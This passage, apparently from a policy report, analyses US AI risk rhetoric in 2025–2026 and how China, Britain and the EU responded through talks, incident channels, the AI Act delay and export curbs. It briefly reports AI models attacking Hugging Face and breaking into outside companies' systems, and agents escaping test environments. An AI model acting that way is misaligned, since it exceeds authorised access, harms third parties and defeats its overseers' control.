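Trump also gave up little by accepting the Accord, since the companies would do the work and pay the auditors. A government that thought the danger imaginary could sign such a pact as easily as one that feared it, so the Accord is weak evidence of what he believes. He had already turned down measures that would have limited the companies more. He scrapped the May order, and later rejected an industry-funded regulator on the advice of Elon Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang, according to The Daily Beast.

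The White House did not let the Accord lapse after the November midterms, however, which suggests that it was not purely an election gesture. On 3 December the task force and the companies set deadlines for four of the Accord's central goals, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They also have January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

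The commitments are still voluntary, but they may come to constrain companies. Kupor and other officials think audits and direct reports to company boards have serious consequences under securities law. A board that has received a written warning about a dangerous model can't easily tell investors later that it knew nothing. The effect will depend on what the auditors are allowed to examine and whether anyone sees their reports. If the deadlines pass without auditors in place, the view that the commitments were an easy political gesture will look much stronger.

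### Different motives inside one government

The administration contains people with quite different fears, so a single explanation is unlikely to fit all of them.

| Officials | Reported position | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Calls catastrophe a hoax, and worries about the economy and China's progress | Sincere disbelief and domestic politics |
| Sacks and Krishnan | Reject the alarm or the idea of imminent human-level AI | Sincere disbelief |
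| Vance | Doubts that America could safely pause alone, and distrusts AI companies' motives | Greater fear of losing |
| Wiles and Bessent | Favour some oversight of new models | Greater fear of losing, at least for Bessent |
| Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael, at the Pentagon | Fear misuse, and want to keep the technology from China | Greater fear of losing |

Bessent's place in the table is based partly on a post quoted by Transformer, in which he wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. The evidence on the Pentagon is weaker. Feedbagel's *Internal factions in Trump administration clash over AI policy direction*, an aggregator's summary, quotes an unnamed senior White House official who described Hegseth and Michael as hawks who are "afraid of it". Michael is also wary of anything that might slow development, according to Curi. The two positions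 are compatible if he most fears an enemy with better AI.

Officials' jobs explain some of these differences. A Treasury secretary has to think about cyberattacks on banks, and a chief of staff has to think about voters who are nervous about AI. Experience also matters. The Daily Beast reports that officials had known since February 2026 about Anthropic's Mythos, a model that could find weaknesses in computer systems, and that they were worried about critical infrastructure by the time it was released in April. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) reports that by May the White House had spent a month arguing over how to regulate such releases, after denouncing that kind of regulation for more than a year. Policy was therefore becoming more cautious several months before Trump's language was at its most dismissive.

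Domestic political incentives are also mixed. Trump's talk pleases investors but divides his own movement, so a president looking only for votes might have chosen a safer position. *Trump bets party, presidency on AI* (Axios, December 2025) reported that Steve Bannon, one of the movement's most influential broadcasters, was attacking the administration over AI, while other supporters warned that the technology would destroy working-class jobs.

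A bluff about AI would require these people to keep to one story, but they have spent months briefing reporters against each other. Their relative influence also shifts. Sacks stepped back from daily work in the first half of 2026, though he could still phone the president, and in October Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over as the president's lead official on AI. An accurate account of what "the administration" believed in May could have been out of date by autumn.

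Kupor insists that there is "no daylight" between the president and anyone else on the need to win, but public agreement is weak evidence of private belief. In a June 2026 interview about the Iran war, Vance said his job was to give the president his honest opinion in private and then support whatever the president decided (Douthat, *JD Vance on the Morality of the Trump Administration*). At the launch of the Accord, he praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). He may have meant it, but by his own account he would have supported the decision in public even if he had argued against it.

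## How China read the statements and what the 2026 talks produced

On 14 September 2026, the day Trump called the danger of AI a hoax, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained about "fear-mongering". Guo was responding to Americans who wanted to slow AI down, though his remark made the two governments seem to agree. Beijing's view of Trump's confidence is harder to establish.

### What the Foreign Ministry was complaining about

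Two days before Guo spoke, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development. He wanted democracies to slow down only as much as they could while keeping American companies ahead of China, and warned that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), published in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, presents Guo's remark as a reply to Amodei.

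Guo said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI. He could have meant fear of AI, fear of China or both. The newspaper's headline refers to fearmongering over China, which suggests that its editors thought he meant fear of China. The remark is so ambiguous that it is poor evidence that Beijing thinks an AI catastrophe is imaginary. In June another spokesperson, Mao Ning, had called AI a new challenge that humanity needed to face together, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026).

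We can also infer little from the ministry's response to Vance's Paris speech about whether Beijing thought he was careless. On 12 February 2025 a reporter asked Guo about the speech, in which Vance had accused authoritarian regimes of misusing AI. According to LaPresse (2025), Guo objected to drawing ideological lines and politicising technology, and said that China supported open-source AI and helped developing countries. Vance had just warned those countries against buying Chinese equipment, so Guo was defending China's reputation as a supplier.

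### An America afraid of losing

Chinese academics and analysts said more about why Washington was playing down the danger. Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the Global Times that American politicians saw China as a strong competitor and worried that it would catch up faster if the United States slowed down or regulated AI. He thought they were increasingly focused on containing China and risked pushing safety aside.

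Xin described a United States government that fears losing the race more than it fears catastrophe. He called its outlook narrow but did not call it irrational. A Chinese official who agreed with him would still expect the United States to keep racing, but out of anxiety about China rather than fearlessness.

Ten days later the Global Times published a second article, which the Russian state outlet Sputnik reprinted as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). The experts in it thought that the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused had the same goal. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that officials wanted to preserve American dominance and that the companies' talk of slowing down was meant to pressure China. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, thought Americans assumed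 that other countries would treat the US the way the US would treat them. He evidently believed that Americans' fear of China was real, though mistaken.

Ma's complaint comes close to defining what a driver wants in Chicken. But the people raising the alarm made the clearest demands on China. Amodei wanted tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. Trump asked China for nothing in his posts. Chinese readers who suspected an American plot to frighten them into holding back therefore had more reason to suspect the people raising the alarm than Trump, who said AI wasn't dangerous.

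Ma also told the Global Times that the United States would not constrain China's progress. He expected the Americans to keep racing and concluded that China would too, whereas in a game of Chicken the same expectation would have been a reason for caution.

These experts spoke to a party newspaper that publishes in English for foreigners. Its editors may have chosen them because they said what the party wanted Americans to hear, and Xi's advisers may tell him something else in private. But people outside the state media described similar reactions. In a Fortune article that ChinaTechNews republished as *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said that China did not need American permission to speed up or slow down. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, called Amodei's letter "self-serving editorializing"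 by a company whose lead was shrinking.

Shengyu Liu, an engineer at the Chinese company DeepSeek, went further and compared Anthropic obtaining advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Liu did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI and wanted the most advanced AI to be cheap and open to everyone. An engineer with this view will respond to American boasting by building faster.

In most of these reactions, the officials and experts describe the United States as an ordinary competitor that wants to stay ahead. Such a competitor is much less frightening than a leader who doesn't mind if everyone dies.

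### Chinese calm about extinction

The tactic also works only if the rival fears an AI catastrophe, and many people in China seem not to. Lily Kuo of The New York Times described this confidence in *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026), writing that the authorities in Beijing could respond to a rogue AI simply by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and hauling in the people responsible.

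A government that expects to switch off any runaway system has little reason to give way, however convincing American indifference is.

Some people in China are more worried. Paul Triolo, who follows Chinese technology policy for the advisory firm DGA, told Fortune that the country's AI safety researchers were very concerned about cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, although the public hardly discussed extinction. In the same week as Guo's remark, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for more government oversight of AI and described the technology as a direct threat to the Communist Party's control. A party that fears losing control of its citizens may regulate chatbots strictly and still think that talk of human extinction is a Western obsession.

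Shutting down a Chinese system in a Chinese data centre would also be more likely to work than shutting down an American one that had copied itself around the world. Chinese officials who understood this would have more reason to fear an American race to develop AI and to want some say over it.

China's calm could itself be a defensive bargaining posture of the kind Schelling described, since a government that dismisses extinction risk is hard to frighten into slowing down. Chinese leaders meanwhile appeal for AI to stay under human control, which requires little of them and makes them look more responsible than the Americans. They have an audience for this message. On 17 July, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech on a "just and equitable" system of global governance, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press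 Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the conference, mostly in the Global South.

The appeals can also put pressure on Washington. In March a reporter asked Jiang Bin, a Defence Ministry spokesman, about reports that the Pentagon was demanding unrestricted use of American companies' AI. Jiang replied that people must control all relevant weapon systems to avoid "technological runaway" (China Daily's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026)). If the United States is ahead in military AI, it would lose more than China would from a rule against autonomous weapons.

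China's calm may be sincere as well as useful. If it were feigned, the security minister would probably not have said publicly that AI threatened the party. Chinese companies also keep releasing models that anyone can download, and nobody can recall a model once people have copies. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, both from the summer of 2026, came close to the best American systems. Beijing could stop such releases, and a government that secretly feared a runaway AI probably would. The simplest interpretation is that Chinese leaders do care about control, by which they mainly mean their own, and have noticed that foreigners like to hear them talk about it.

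### From Beijing to New York

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. The first, in Beijing from 13 to 15 May, came amid several quarrels. One was over a memo in which Michael Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

Trade dominated the results. Asia Times (2026) reported that China made commitments on soybeans, energy and aircraft. Both presidents also endorsed what the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May called a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) counted few major new deals and judged that the strategic competition had not changed. On AI, Fudan University (2026) had every reason to praise the summit, but credited it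 only with bringing the subject into a more pragmatic framework for talks.

On 21 July Reuters reported that the two governments were planning AI talks. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They may have been flattering their own government, but they portrayed the United States as worried, which is nearly the opposite of the reputation that feigned recklessness is supposed to create.

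The talks took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, as part of a round of trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, represented the United States. Xinhua's report, which China Daily published as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers AI in one sentence at the end.

Six days after Trump's "hoax" posts, the American side proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Bessent was asking China to help manage a danger that the president had just told the public did not exist, which gave anyone in Beijing who had taken the posts as American policy reason to reconsider.

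### The September agreement

Xi was at the White House four days later. Both governments then announced they were setting up a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two official texts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, are almost identical, but the American one refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese one to an "AI Dialogue".

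The White House said both leaders had agreed to adopt Trump's term, but China's State Council did not use it in its own announcement of the deal. The choice of term is trivial, but it is one of the few points on which the United States publicly reported that China had accepted an American preference.

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government explained what would count as an incident or what it would have to tell the other. Even a vague channel could be useful. If an American AI system accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might take it for an attack, and an early warning could stop them from retaliating. But sending such a warning doesn't require a government to slow its AI development.

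Kratsios made clear that the dialogue was not a step towards regulation. He wrote that the United States was committed to diplomacy on the subject, but that talks must not "drift toward global governance". Xi had told Trump at the White House that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Business Times interpreted this as some openness to setting boundaries. Xi did not say what the boundaries should be or offer to accept one first.

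### Whether the dialogue has met

The dialogue has met once, if the New York session counts. China's Commerce Ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The official texts also refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments seem to have counted New York as the first. (Officials of the Biden administration had already held AI talks with China in Geneva in May 2024.)

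The second session is more doubtful. The American text scheduled it for "by November 2026" and the Chinese text for November itself. China kept showing interest, and in late September it called the dialogue an important pathway for advancing AI (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026)). In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent said the two countries had "begun that important work" by establishing the dialogue, and described the incident channel as something they were still setting up (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)).

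By early December there was no public report that the November session had taken place. Trump and Xi did discuss AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and officials might count that as the session. But the presidents talked for only about an hour and also covered Iran, farm exports and other topics, which left little time for questions such as how to test a dangerous model.

### The Shenzhen understanding

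On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. China had long criticised such controls.

Xi nevertheless went to the airport to meet Trump, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reported that the summit produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, mentioned "minimum guardrails" for AI but did not describe them.

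Bessent was more specific in a television interview the next day (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). He first said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. A drone that chose its own target during a battle would break the first rule but might comply with the other two. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

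It is hard to call this a Chinese concession, because Jiang Bin had asked for more in March, when he said that people must control all relevant weapon systems. Xi had also agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. If either side moved in Shenzhen, it was the United States, given the Pentagon's reported demand for unrestricted use of AI. Even that move was small, because Pentagon rules have called for human judgment over the use of force since 2012.

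### Who asked for what

| Subject | Who wanted it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | The US proposed an alert system in September | Both agreed, and were still setting it up in November |
| Talks on AI risks | Both, though Chinese commentators said the US asked first | One session in September, and no report of a second |
| The name "super intelligence" | The US | The US says both agreed, but China's announcement says "AI" |
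| Human involvement in military decisions | China said so publicly in March | Both agreed, by Bessent's account |
| Looser controls on AI chips | China | The US tightened them in November |
| An end to distillation of American models | The US | China rejects the accusation |
| Slower AI development | Altman and Amodei | Neither government accepted it |

Each government held firm where it had most at stake, and the two agreed only on things that let both continue what they were already doing. Bessent said Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced AI chip China could buy, and credited Trump with a "very firm line". China's Commerce Ministry called the distillation charges groundless and further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)).

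### What a Chinese swerve would have looked like

China could have swerved by capping the computing power its companies could use to train a model, or by delaying their most advanced systems until outsiders had tested them. It could also have stopped the release of downloadable models or let inspectors into its largest data centres. Any of these steps would count as a win for American indifference only if Chinese officials took it because they expected the Americans not to stop.

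China announced no such step at any of the three summits. Its AI commitments apply equally to the United States, and none limits how fast either country can develop the technology.

China has ordered few of the H200s it was allowed to buy, as a government that wanted to slow down might well do. This is the fact that looks most like a swerve, but Bessent's explanation suggests that China is still racing. He said the Chinese were trying to build their own chips, which would make them less dependent on the United States. He thought they were many years behind, so China may lose computing power in the meantime. If so, it is accepting the loss to become a stronger competitor later.

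China could also be holding back in secret. For example, one of its laboratories may have shelved a dangerous project. But the American government could hardly count this as a concession if it didn't know about it.

### Did dismissal win anything?

It is hard to credit Trump's denials with producing the talks, because the two governments were already planning them by July and he did not call the danger a hoax until September. His officials had been playing it down since early 2025, so their earlier statements could have had some influence. But the Biden administration, which spoke openly about AI risk, had obtained much the same things from Beijing: a round of talks and a statement about human control of weapons. The comparison is rough, because China was further behind in AI in 2024 and Biden's agreement covered only nuclear weapons. Still, it gives no sign that playing down the risk got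 the United States a better deal.

A shared interest in avoiding accidents explains the content of the September agreement better. Both countries want to avoid mistaking a malfunction for an attack, and they can warn each other without giving anything up. This shared interest also explains why the agreement went no further. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but both have also proclaimed AI's value in global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

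Trade probably explains much of the timing of the AI talks and the choice of negotiators. The officials who discussed AI in New York were also trying to save a tariff truce that was due to expire in November. They extended it by two months, although China was behind on a pledge to buy $17 billion of farm goods and American officials said its rare-earth deliveries were falling short (ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026)). An AI dialogue let China show goodwill during these disputes without giving up much. But nobody has reported an explicit exchange of AI talks for the truce, and the talks might have happened without it.

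AI incidents are the most likely reason for the American request. By the time Bessent proposed an alert system, OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems, and White House officials had been worrying about cyberattacks for months. Officials with these worries could be expected to ask for a channel for reporting incidents. If their bargaining strategy had relied on indifference, they would have waited for China to ask.

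The companies' public pressure came late. Amodei and Altman made their appeals in mid-September, after the planning had begun, and OpenAI called for secure channels between governments only in the week of the summit, after Bessent had made his proposal. The appeals may have moved AI up the presidents' agenda, but both governments rejected the slowdown the two executives had asked for.

A better case for the American approach is that it kept the agreement weak, which was a success if Washington wanted to avoid commitments. A government that can do without a deal has less reason to make concessions to get one. Triolo said before the summit that Xi wanted a "serious dialogue on frontier AI model safety", but Xi got an exchange of views with no public agenda.

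But China was not pressing for limits on development either, so it is unclear whether the Americans had much pressure to resist. They could also have refused limits without denying the danger. Kratsios did roughly that when he objected to global governance without commenting on the size of the risk.

There is also little evidence for the opposite worry, from the trust game, that American talk would make China race harder. The commentators Asia Times described in July expected Chinese companies to become more self-sufficient, but in response to American export controls. A chip ban affects what a Chinese company can build next year, while a post about a hoax mostly confirms what its managers already believed about the United States.

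## How Europe, Britain and other states responded

America's allies also hear a president's remarks about AI risk, and he may have more power over them than over China. European governments depend on American AI, cloud computing and troops. Their main dispute with Washington over AI is about regulation and trade, so American officials can make specific demands and threaten a tariff if they aren't met.

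The Americans, though, want Europe to have fewer rules, which is the opposite of a swerve. A European government that gave in to Washington would drop its own precautions, leaving Americans slightly less safe if AI is dangerous.

Dismissive talk could lead Europe to drop its precautions even without a threat. Suppose a European safety rule costs Europe 5. It is worth 8 if the United States adopts a similar rule but only 3 if it doesn't, because most of the danger comes from American systems. If *g* is the chance that the United States does so, the rule is worth 3 + 5*g* on average, and Europe should adopt it only if *g* is above 0.4. An American president who calls the danger a hoax lowers *g*, while a tariff threat raises the cost of the rule. If the threat adds 2 to the cost, Europe should adopt the rule only if *g* is above 0.8.

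A tariff threat could affect any European rule, but dismissing catastrophic AI risk should affect only some. For example, a rule that protects job applicants from a biased hiring program is useful in Europe whatever the Americans do, so Europeans have no reason to drop it when they hear that AI catastrophe is a hoax.

### Who signed in Paris

Most governments at the Paris summit signed its declaration, although the United States refused. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries signed, including France, India and China. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave a total of 64 signatories, including bodies such as the European Union. It named Australia, New Zealand and Singapore among them, all of which work closely with Washington.

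The signatories gave up little by signing the declaration. In the text on the Canadian Prime Minister's website, they support AI that is ethical, safe and secure, and promise to bridge digital divides, but they don't agree to limit how fast anyone develops AI. The declaration therefore shows that American partners were willing to differ from Washington in public, but not that they would sacrifice much to do so.

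Britain was the most prominent ally that refused to sign the declaration. Baroness Twycross, a government minister, gave the official reasons in a letter to another member of the House of Lords, writing that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but found it unclear about global governance and too weak on "harder questions around national security" (Twycross, 2025). The Law Gazette observed that Britain and the United States had refused "apparently for contrary reasons", since Britain seemed to find the text too vague while Vance complained about excessive caution.

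Some people doubted the British explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, said it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* reported that the prime minister's spokesman insisted "this isn't about the US", though he would probably have said that in any case. Governments can usually sign a harmless text they find too weak and ask for more, as Britain did with many earlier declarations on other subjects, so a wish to avoid annoying Trump may well have played some part. But Britain also signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, and five months later Twycross was still promising AI legislation that would fit "a broader global approach to AI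 security".

*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that several other countries also refused to sign the declaration. All of them had taken part in the series of summits that began with Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. RUSI adds that many people partly attributed the American refusal to the declaration's language on diversity and inclusion. If they were right, the refusal had little to do with catastrophic risk, and other governments had no reason to treat it as a sign that the US did not fear that risk.

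### A new name for Britain's safety institute

Three days after Vance's speech, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The British government took the word "safety" out of its AI institute's name in February 2025, four months before the Trump administration did the same to the American institute. The timing makes the British change look like a gesture to Washington, since Vance had just promised to keep American AI free of ideological bias. But the government dropped only the subjects that annoyed American conservatives, and the institute kept working on risks that could kill large numbers of people. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million programme of research on keeping advanced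 AI under control.

If Britain renamed the institute as a concession, it gave up little beyond the old name and some work on bias. The change may even have protected the institute's work on catastrophic risk by making that work easier for Americans to support.

### Macron and von der Leyen in Paris

European leaders were already promising lighter regulation when Vance arrived. On 10 February, the day before Vance spoke, French President Emmanuel Macron said Europe had to "resynchronise with the rest of the world" and simplify its rules. He had also announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. Macron still wanted international governance and argued that people would reject AI if they couldn't trust it.

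Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, took a similar position at the summit. She announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, defended the EU's AI Act as a single set of rules for the whole bloc, and promised to "cut red tape", according to Mondaq's *EU Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive*. European leaders had already started moving in the direction Vance was urging, so it is hard to tell how much he influenced what followed.

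### The AI liability directive

Vance's quickest apparent success came on the day of his speech, when the Commission adopted a work programme that listed the AI liability directive for withdrawal. The Commission had proposed the directive in September 2022 to help people sue over harm from AI. It would have let courts order companies to hand over technical documents and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to the harm unless the company showed otherwise.

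Datta and Hartmann (2025) reported in *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation* that the Commission had added the directive to the list of withdrawals in its final work programme after criticism at the summit. Although the whole programme would have taken longer to write, officials could have added one item at short notice. The timing is therefore consistent with American influence but doesn't show that there was any.

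The European Commission said it was withdrawing the proposed AI Liability Directive because there was "no foreseeable agreement", according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. A week later, Ioana Mazilescu, one of the Commission's justice officials, told a parliamentary committee that the main cause was difficulties with the proposal, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, told the Financial Times that the Commission wanted to make Europe more competitive by reducing bureaucracy. Dataconomy summarised the interview as a denial of pressure from Trump.

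The deadlock is the most convincing of these explanations, because the directive could not become law without member states' agreement. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor before the summit. Members of the European Parliament were also divided. Some thought the directive unnecessary and premature, while Axel Voss, a German member who supported it, blamed the withdrawal on pressure from industry lobbyists. The Commission also withdrew a long-delayed regulation on electronic privacy in the same programme, which suggests that it was clearing out stalled proposals more generally.

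Vance may have hastened the end of a proposal that had already stalled. Even if he did, he gained little relevant to catastrophic risk. The threat of lawsuits might make companies somewhat more careful, but lawsuits cannot compensate people killed in a catastrophe.

### Delaying the AI Act

The AI Act matters more, and the evidence of American pressure on it is stronger. The Act came into force in 2024 and puts the strictest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring, education, credit and policing. Most of those duties were due to apply from August 2026.

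In July 2025, five months after the Paris speech, the Commission publicly rejected calls to pause the AI Act, according to TechInformed, but by November it was preparing to pause parts of it. Reuters' *EU weighs pausing parts of landmark AI act* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that companies such as Meta and Alphabet had urged a pause for months. The Trump administration had warned against measures that could provoke trade tensions, and the EU had been "engaging" with it over changes to the Act and other digital rules.

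That is ordinary commercial pressure, a demand backed by a penalty. Other governments could worry about a trade war with the Americans whether or not they thought the Americans feared an AI catastrophe.

European companies wanted a delay too. Semafor's *EU mulls AI Act pullback to catch up in AI race* (2025) mentions lobbying by European technology groups and complaints from banks and energy companies. In a trade group's survey, nearly 60% of small European technology businesses said regulation had caused them delays. The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025) puts the American pressure first but also describes the plan as part of an effort to compete with the United States and China.

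Europe's worry about competitiveness predated both the Paris summit and Trump's second election. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned in a September 2024 report that European technology rules were holding companies back. Two months later, EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution". The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* traces the change to the AI Act back to their appeals. The change was one of ten packages to simplify EU law, and the others covered subjects such as farming, defence and food safety. That range makes it unlikely that the Commission started simplifying its rules to please Vance.

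Companies also needed technical standards to show that their high-risk systems complied, and those standards weren't ready. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the delay was partly meant to give companies access to the standards before their duties began. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

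The European Parliament approved the changes on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The same law bans AI that makes fake nude images of people without their consent. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. The law took effect on 27 July, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) advised companies not to mistake it for a broad pause. The law also gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a larger role in enforcement, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

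The Commission postponed the AI Act's rules on things like hiring and credit, which protect Europeans whatever Washington does, but not its rules on catastrophic risk. Since August 2025, the Act has required companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including loss of control. Those duties began on schedule, six months after Vance's speech. If American indifference to catastrophe had convinced Europeans that it was pointless to act alone, one would expect them to have lost interest in these rules first.

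Cost and trade pressure explain this pattern better than the idea that dismissive talk discouraged Europe. The comparison isn't perfect, because the rules on powerful models affect only a few companies and needed fewer technical standards. But if the United States won a concession on the AI Act, it probably did so with tariffs and the help of European companies that also wanted it.

### Europe's calls for restraint in September 2026

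Europe's tone changed in September 2026. Constantin reported that the European Commission called for global rules on AI before Trump's meeting with Xi, in the same week that Trump said he had no concerns about extinction. By 15 September, the day after the "hoax" posts, Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) was describing both Europe and China as calling for guardrails.

Von der Leyen went into more detail the next day in her annual State of the Union speech. She warned that AI might make hacking far worse than anyone had imagined, and that models able to improve themselves were becoming more of a threat (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*). She called on the world's leading developers to "pace the frontier" and said Europe would work with Canada, Britain and others on testing models, verification and early warning.

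Von der Leyen justified this response by citing AI agents that had escaped their test environments, and she argued that if the people developing the technology thought it was time to slow down, Europe should be equally clear. The bargaining theory would instead explain the response as a frightened Europe becoming more careful because the Americans seemed careless. Trump's dismissal came in the middle of these warnings, so its effect cannot be separated from theirs.

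Europe also wasn't conceding anything, since it had no leading model to hold back. Von der Leyen said that Europeans did not need to develop the most advanced technology to get the most value from it. She was therefore asking American companies to slow down when Europe had little to lose. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists a modest first step, a meeting with the main AI companies to discuss how Europe can support what they are already doing.

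Critics told Soares and Jahangir that the speech didn't match the Commission's conduct. Bram Vranken, who campaigns against corporate lobbying, said von der Leyen was praising guardrails after working with the technology industry to weaken the EU's digital rules. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, welcomed her directness but wanted "clear red lines" and an explanation of what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system was under control. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute complained that von der Leyen had copied Dario Amodei's language almost wholesale.

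Crider's complaint points to a disadvantage for the American government. Europe was still getting its ideas about AI safety from the United States, but from the head of a company whose warnings the president was ridiculing.

### Cut off from American models

The clearest shock to allies in 2026 came in June, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government cited national security, according to *Trump ban on AI access to foreign users* (Alencar, 2026). *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that British officials spent a weekend asking for an exemption, and that a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of one.

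A British official could learn more from that order than from the "hoax" posts three months later. The administration evidently thought some AI models were dangerous enough to keep from its closest ally. It was also willing to hurt an American company's sales to do so, which makes the order a fairly costly signal. But the order showed fear of AI in foreign hands, and an administration can have that fear while thinking runaway AI is nonsense.

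Saran (2026), in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, argued that Britain could not rely on allies and should build more of its own technology. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not offered the AI Security Institute access to a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power*, called this humbling for the institute, whose early access had always depended on the goodwill of American companies and, officials now suspected, the American government.

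An institute that can't examine the best models can't do much to set standards for them. American influence over safety standards therefore comes partly from having those models, and the US government doesn't lose that advantage by dismissing catastrophic risk.

### Plans among middle powers

Several "middle powers", countries with international influence other than the United States and China, have started to plan for cooperation that doesn't depend on Washington. In April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work on AI security with countries such as France, Germany and Canada. She added that this should not weaken Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The same article reports that the five largest US cloud companies control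 about 70% of the world's AI computing power.

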